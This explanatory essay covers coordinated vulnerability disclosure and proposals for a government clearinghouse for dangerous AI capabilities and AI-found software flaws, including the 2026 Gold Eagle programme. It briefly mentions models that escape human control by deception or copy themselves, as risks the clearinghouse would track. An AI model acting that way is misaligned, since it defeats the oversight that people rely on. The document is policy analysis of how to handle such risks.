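People can use sensitive data for some purposes without reading them. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes SecureDNA, a free system for checking DNA orders that began at MIT in 2019. The system encrypts both the customer's order and the list of dangerous sequences, and compares them while they are encrypted. The DNA company learns whether an order matches the list, but cannot read the list to find out which sequences are dangerous. A scientist who wants to study the sequences or train a model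 on them would still have to ask for access.

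## What can a government clearinghouse do for dual-use AI results?

IBBIS keeps the sensitive files from one protein study, but a researcher with the next dangerous result still has to work out whom to tell. Computer security researchers have had a place to report software flaws since 1988, when DARPA funded a centre after a computer worm spread that year. The centre, now called CERT/CC and run by Carnegie Mellon University, passes the reports to the companies that can fix the flaws. In 2024 a group of policy researchers proposed a similar office for dangerous AI abilities. The US government opened a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle in July 2026, but it handles software flaws, many of them found by AI, rather than the abilities of AI models themselves.

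### How coordinated disclosure works

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure means privately telling a software maker about a flaw, then publishing it after a fix or a deadline. Suppose a researcher discovers that a specially written message lets an attacker take over a popular mail server. She can tell the maker herself. If a dozen companies use the same faulty code, or the maker ignores her, she can go to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which checks her report, works out which companies' products have the flaw, and contacts those companies. Everyone agrees to an embargo, a promise to keep the details private until a set date. On that date, the makers release their patches, and the researcher publishes her findings and gets credit for them.

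CERT/CC normally publishes vulnerabilities after 45 days even if no patch exists, and the threat of publication seems to push vendors to release patches sooner. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. A coordinator that kept vulnerabilities secret indefinitely could therefore leave customers worse off.

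During the embargo, people label what they share using the Traffic Light Protocol. Hackaday explains that red information is for named recipients only, amber is for an organisation and those of its clients who need to know, green is for a trusted community, and clear is for anyone. The labels have no legal force and work only because people in the field agree to respect them, which makes them a publication norm.

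### What early publication does to attacks

Two studies measured how much this arrangement hinders attackers. *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, 2012) examined flaws that security companies had bought from researchers and reported privately to the software makers, much as a coordinator would. Critics feared that the details would leak from these programmes. Using two years of alerts from intrusion detection systems, the study found that attackers were less likely to exploit the purchased flaws, that attacks on them spread less, and that there were fewer attempts overall.

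In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), Mitra and Ransbotham compared security flaws disclosed immediately and in full with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure brought the first attack sooner, made attacks spread faster and exposed more of the target firms to them. The total number of attacks was about the same in both cases, so limited disclosure seems to have delayed attacks without preventing many of them.

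The difference was larger in periods when many flaws became public at once. Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that attackers may choose busy periods because defenders are overstretched. If AI tools now keep defenders busy all the time, coordination may help more than it did in the period they studied.

Neither study was an experiment, and the flaws researchers chose to report privately may have differed from those they posted online. The alerts also date from the mid-2000s and record attempted break-ins, not successful ones. The direction of the effect is probably still right, but its size could be quite different now that attackers can use AI to write exploits.

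### The broken embargoes of October 2026

In October 2026 several embargoes failed within a few weeks. Someone leaked a flaw nicknamed php2shell on the website Hacker News a day early. Reports of a batch of flaws in the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, were sent to a public mailing list instead of the private security one. A firmware maker, AMI, publicly posted its fix for a 16-year-old flaw in the software that starts most servers, although the parties had planned to keep the flaw secret until January. Once researchers noticed the fix, the project responsible for the code had little choice but to publish a warning.

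Much of the harm in the php2shell case came from other people's reactions. The security company Akamai complained that researchers and vendors had raced to confirm and reproduce the flaw, and that one of them had published a reconstruction before a patch existed. Attempts to exploit the flaw began before most administrators knew about it. But Hackaday reported that groups were still struggling to show a complete working attack, so the flaw may have been less serious than the reaction suggested.

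Some researchers also refuse to take part. A report on Tailscale, a tool for building private networks, came out the same month without private notice. Its author argued that the systems were already vulnerable and that publicity would get them fixed sooner. The study of patch times gives that argument some support.

Embargoes also broke before AI. In 2018, a six-month embargo on Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in computer processors, ended six days early. An early leak is more dangerous today because, with AI tools, it now takes only hours to turn a description of a flaw into a working exploit. Any clearinghouse for AI results would also risk leaks, since it would have to give many people information that all of them must keep secret.

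### Extending the model to AI capabilities

O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, proposed an office that would do for AI abilities roughly what CERT/CC does for software. They developed the idea with 66 experts from government, industry, research groups and universities. Their definition of a dangerous ability comes from a 2023 executive order and covers making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws on a large scale, or escaping human control by deception.

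Most reports would come from the five to ten companies developing the most advanced models, and these companies would preferably be legally required to report. Outside evaluators, independent researchers, government testers and employees could also report, and employees would have legal protection against retaliation.

A report would identify the model, list every test of dangerous abilities the company had run, with the results, and describe the safeguards and the computing used in training. It would leave out the model's design, training data and training techniques, because rivals or thieves could use them. The government would therefore learn what the model can do without learning how to build it. If a report leaked, rivals would still learn that those abilities are possible, which can help them considerably, as GPT-3 showed.

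The coordinator would check each report and pass it to a standing working group for that kind of risk. The proposal suggests that CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, lead on cyberattacks, the health department on biological weapons, and the nuclear security agency on nuclear ones. The groups would include companies and outside experts. No existing agency is clearly suited to deal with models that act on their own or copy themselves, so the coordinator would handle those reports until it found a better agency for them. Reports of threats to hundreds of lives would go to the President and the National Security Council.

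The office would sort reports by urgency into categories such as "Track", "Attend" and "Act", as CISA already does with software flaws. O'Brien and colleagues prefer this to a score out of ten because the recipient can see from the category what to do next. They estimate that 15 staff and about $8 million a year could handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. With 1,000 reports, each member of staff would have to handle more than one a week, and some would take weeks to check.

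Many of the experts said that existing definitions were too vague. A company that fears punishment for missing something may report everything and overwhelm the office, while another may report nothing because it isn't sure the law protects its report. Several also warned that if each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, no single report will look alarming, so the working groups would eventually have to follow progress continuously.

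### Following one finding through the system

One of the proposal's two worked scenarios concerns a biological design tool. Each new version has produced a larger share of virus designs that might work. Academic researchers test the newest version before release and find that, with extra training on pathogen data, it could speed up the development of biological weapons. It can also design proteins that DNA companies' screening software would not recognise.

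The researchers tell the company what they found, and the company must report it to the coordinator. If the company doesn't report it, the researchers can go to the coordinator directly. The coordinator sends the report to the biological working group, whose leader repeats the test in a government laboratory and brings in the other agencies that need to know. According to forecasts, many more developers could build a similar tool within 6 to 12 months, and some might give it away.

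During that time, the group may ask the company to limit the tool to people who belong to an institution and have a reasonable purpose. It works with DNA companies on screening that doesn't depend on resemblance to known pathogens. It could also press for every design to carry a signed certificate showing what the user asked the tool to make, so that a DNA company could look for signs of harmful intent. Another agency explores whether the tool can help design vaccines.

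Microsoft's researchers had found a real case of the screening problem the year before, and had to work out for themselves whom to tell. A coordinator might have spared them some of that work. But the scenario depends on the company still controlling its tool and on few people knowing what it can do. O'Brien and colleagues say that at least one of these conditions has to hold until defenders are ready. If the developer had already posted the weights, a request to limit access would come too late, and the group would have only the slower measures left.

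### The order of 2 June 2026

The proposal built on the 2023 executive order, which required companies to report some test results. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. His own order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up two separate schemes, and participation is voluntary.

In one, the Treasury leads an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", with advice from CISA, the NSA and the national cyber director. The clearinghouse is to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm that they are real, and set priorities for fixing them and distributing patches. It works with AI companies and with operators of critical infrastructure who choose to join.

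The other scheme concerns the models. The NSA's director uses a classified test of cyber abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it goes to "other trusted partners". These partners also get the model before its public release, so defenders as a whole may get a longer head start. The developer and the government choose the partners together. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, industry representatives had argued that a longer timeline would slow product releases.

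The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or advance approval of new models. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* presented this as a balance between innovation and security, in contrast to President Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". But ten days later, the government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' cooperation. A developer might hesitate to volunteer its next model just after the government has made another company suspend its models.

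### What Gold Eagle does

The government announced Gold Eagle on 14 July, twelve days after the order's deadline. Officials said it was already receiving reports through a platform built with help from Carnegie Mellon, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. They also planned to use Anthropic's Mythos to look for flaws. The system for distributing findings without leaking them was still being built.

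In August CISA explained how Gold Eagle fits with VINCE, its existing platform for coordinated disclosure. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* describes Gold Eagle as an added stage before VINCE that takes in reports, checks whether each flaw is real and removes duplicates. Reports that meet the usual standards then become cases in VINCE, where the normal disclosure process continues. CISA said Gold Eagle would supplement, not replace, what companies and volunteers already do.

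The table compares Gold Eagle with the order's other scheme and with the 2024 proposal.

| | The 2024 proposal | Gold Eagle | Early access under the June order |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government receives | Evidence that a model has a dangerous ability | Reports of flaws in software | The model itself |
| Risks covered | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks |
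| Must developers take part? | Preferably yes | No | No |
| Who acts on it? | A working group for that risk | Software makers and operators | Government testers, then chosen partners |

Neither part of the order creates a place for a company to report that its model can help someone make a nerve agent, or for a scientist to report an unpublished paper on disguising dangerous genes. The scientist could still call an official, but the order gives no office the job of passing her result on. This gap exists partly because software flaws are much easier to route. Each flaw usually has an owner who can fix it, and CISA had decades of practice to build on.

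### The government's case, and the doubts

The government argues that AI finds more flaws than people can sort through. Gold Eagle is meant to stop several teams from searching the same program while other programs go unchecked. Cybersecurity Dive says the goal is to spread people and AI tools across the widest possible range of software. Mosk found that outside researchers had begun to spread out on their own after Anthropic's Glasswing programme started, but a central office could direct them to important software that has been neglected.

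Checking reports is also useful in itself. A ProjectDiscovery survey covered in Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) found that at nearly half of organisations with 5,000 or more employees, security teams close or postpone reports of flaws without fully verifying them, mostly for lack of time. These teams could act sooner on reports that someone had already confirmed.

The clearinghouse can tell a company which flaw is urgent, but it can't order anyone to fix it, as SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) points out. This fits the view of experts in Geller's August article, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). They expected some help in deciding what to patch first, but thought official promises, such as the White House's talk of patching "at a speed and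 scale never seen before", were overblown.

A clearinghouse also can't shorten the time customers take to install a patch. The EU's cybersecurity agency found that 45% of the IT service providers it surveyed took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems. If finding flaws is no longer the slow step, taking in reports faster may only add to the backlog of patches waiting to be installed.

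Funding for the clearinghouse and legal protection for the companies that share information with it are also uncertain. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse for the 2027 financial year. A 2015 law protects companies that share information about cyber threats, but National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* warned that its core protections were authorised only until 30 September 2026. An official told reporters that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". The law had already lapsed for several weeks in autumn 2025, so a company's lawyers would have reason to be cautious even after another short extension.

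The government seems to have published no results. The July announcement gave no figures, and there is still no public count of reports received, duplicates removed or flaws fixed. The most useful measure would be the time from a report to an installed patch, compared with the time for similar flaws that never passed through Gold Eagle. A count of reports alone would be of little use, since AI tools can produce any number of them.

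### When there is no patch

Some software flaws have no good fix. The server flaw that AMI exposed in October will probably remain for years in machines that no longer receive updates, and a coordinator can only tell owners to switch off the feature that contains it. OpenAI and Cisco have released a tool called Shirudo for Linux flaws that can be patched, but not immediately. According to another of Help Net Security's weekly reviews, it blocks the particular behaviour a flaw depends on while the owner works on a patch, which can take weeks.

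A mathematical discovery could be much worse. Suppose an AI laboratory's model finds a fast way to break RSA encryption. An update couldn't repair RSA, so every bank, phone maker and government that uses it would have to replace it. The US standards agency NIST began looking for replacements in 2016, because quantum computers may one day break RSA, and published the first standards in 2024. The government hopes to finish the change by 2035, so even with years of warning, replacing RSA would take almost two decades.

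A 45-day deadline would be reckless here, but the laboratory couldn't safely keep quiet for a decade either, because someone else may make the same discovery within a few years, as happened to GCHQ with RSA. A clearinghouse could have trusted experts check the result. It could also quietly help the most important systems change first.

A clearinghouse would find it hard to warn people off a cipher without showing attackers which one to study, and a firmer warning would give them a clearer hint. In 2015 the NSA announced plans to move to encryption that could resist quantum computers, and advised some organisations not to spend heavily on one of the existing methods. Some people wondered whether the agency had found a weakness it would not talk about. The cryptographers Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes examined this and other theories about the announcement in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*.

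For a result like this, a clearinghouse can help decide who makes changes first and when to publish, but it can't offer the short, clearly defined delay that makes coordinated disclosure work for ordinary flaws.

### Companies and countries that do not report

Companies have sensible reasons to keep findings from the government. O'Brien and colleagues list leaks of trade secrets, damage to reputation and legal trouble. For instance, a tester who gets a model to produce nuclear secrets might break the Atomic Energy Act by receiving them. The 2024 proposal would exempt reports from freedom-of-information requests, and it suggests contracts that limit what agencies may do with them. The June order also offers protection for confidential information, but the Congressional Research Service says participating companies may face probing questions about their models' design and training data, which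 the 2024 proposal would leave out.

Better terms will attract companies that are already willing to report, but will do little to persuade a company that expects a report to delay its product. If four out of five leading developers take part, the fifth may have the dangerous model, and the other four may begin to doubt that reporting is worthwhile. O'Brien and his colleagues therefore want to require companies to report, with penalties for false or missing reports.

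Two existing laws are partial examples of such a duty. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large AI developers to send the state summaries of certain catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting. It covers software flaws, not AI abilities, but it applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe. A similar American rule could apply to a Chinese developer with American customers, though probably not to one that only posts its weights online.

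The 2024 proposal covers only American companies and law, and leaves other countries for later research. An American office could still test foreign open-weight models and tell software makers and DNA companies what to prepare for. But it could not ask the developer to wait, and it would usually get its results after release, when attackers could be running the same tests.

A responsible foreign laboratory might also hesitate to confide in the US Treasury when the NSA is one of the Treasury's advisers. It would be more likely to tell its own government, and governments would then have to decide what to tell each other. The proposal suggests sharing with close intelligence allies or through bodies that already control the spread of weapons materials. Warning only allies helps them prepare, but it leaves out much of the world's software and many of its laboratories.

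### A break-in at the clearinghouse

A single store of unrepaired flaws is a better target for hackers than the same flaws scattered among a hundred companies. The Congressional Research Service raised this risk before Gold Eagle opened. In January 2024, hackers broke into a comparable store, a CISA system where chemical plants had filed their security plans. CISA found no evidence of theft but had to warn the companies that their data might have been stolen.

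Organisations that receive results from a clearinghouse can also leak them. Microsoft runs a programme that gives selected security companies details of flaws shortly before it releases patches, so that they can protect their customers. In 2012, after attack code for a Windows flaw appeared online, Microsoft expelled a Chinese company from the programme for breaking its confidentiality agreement. Sharing results with more organisations helps more defenders, but it also gives attackers more places to find the details.

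A clearinghouse can limit the damage from a leak by storing less information. It can delete the details of a flaw once the patch is out, or keep only a description and leave the working exploit with the finder. Capability reports would be safer to store in that, under the 2024 proposal, they would not contain the model or its training methods. But they would stay sensitive for longer, because there may never be a patch that makes them safe to publish.

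### An agency that would rather use the flaw

An intelligence agency that learns of a flaw in a foreign government's computers may want to exploit it before anyone fixes it. The June order gives the NSA a part in both of its schemes but doesn't specify whether the agency may use what Gold Eagle receives. The NSA has a reason to exploit such flaws, since the White House says its March cyber strategy is meant to use American capabilities for "both offensive and defensive missions".

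The US government decides whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several agencies weigh the flaw's intelligence value against the danger of leaving it open. The best-known failure involved EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for Windows that the agency reportedly used for more than five years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the exploit and published it in April 2017, a month after Microsoft released a patch. In May, attackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England that had not installed the patch.

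Keeping a flaw secret makes more sense if nobody else is likely to find it. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, RAND Corporation, 2017) studied about 200 secret exploits and estimated that outsiders would discover and disclose about 5.7% of the underlying flaws in a year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used other data and estimated a rate of 15% to 20%. Both figures predate capable AI tools. Help Net Security reports that in November Amazon said a group linked to China had used AI agents to find and exploit an unknown flaw in medical imaging software with little human direction. If such discoveries become common, an agency that keeps a flaw secret will more often be leaving it open for someone else to exploit.

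Congress or the President could require Gold Eagle to pass every confirmed flaw to the software maker by a fixed date, with no exception for intelligence agencies. The NSA would lose some chances to exploit flaws, though it could still search for its own. Without such a rule, a researcher who suspects the NSA will keep her report for itself can send it straight to the software maker, and Gold Eagle may not learn of the flaw until the patch comes out.
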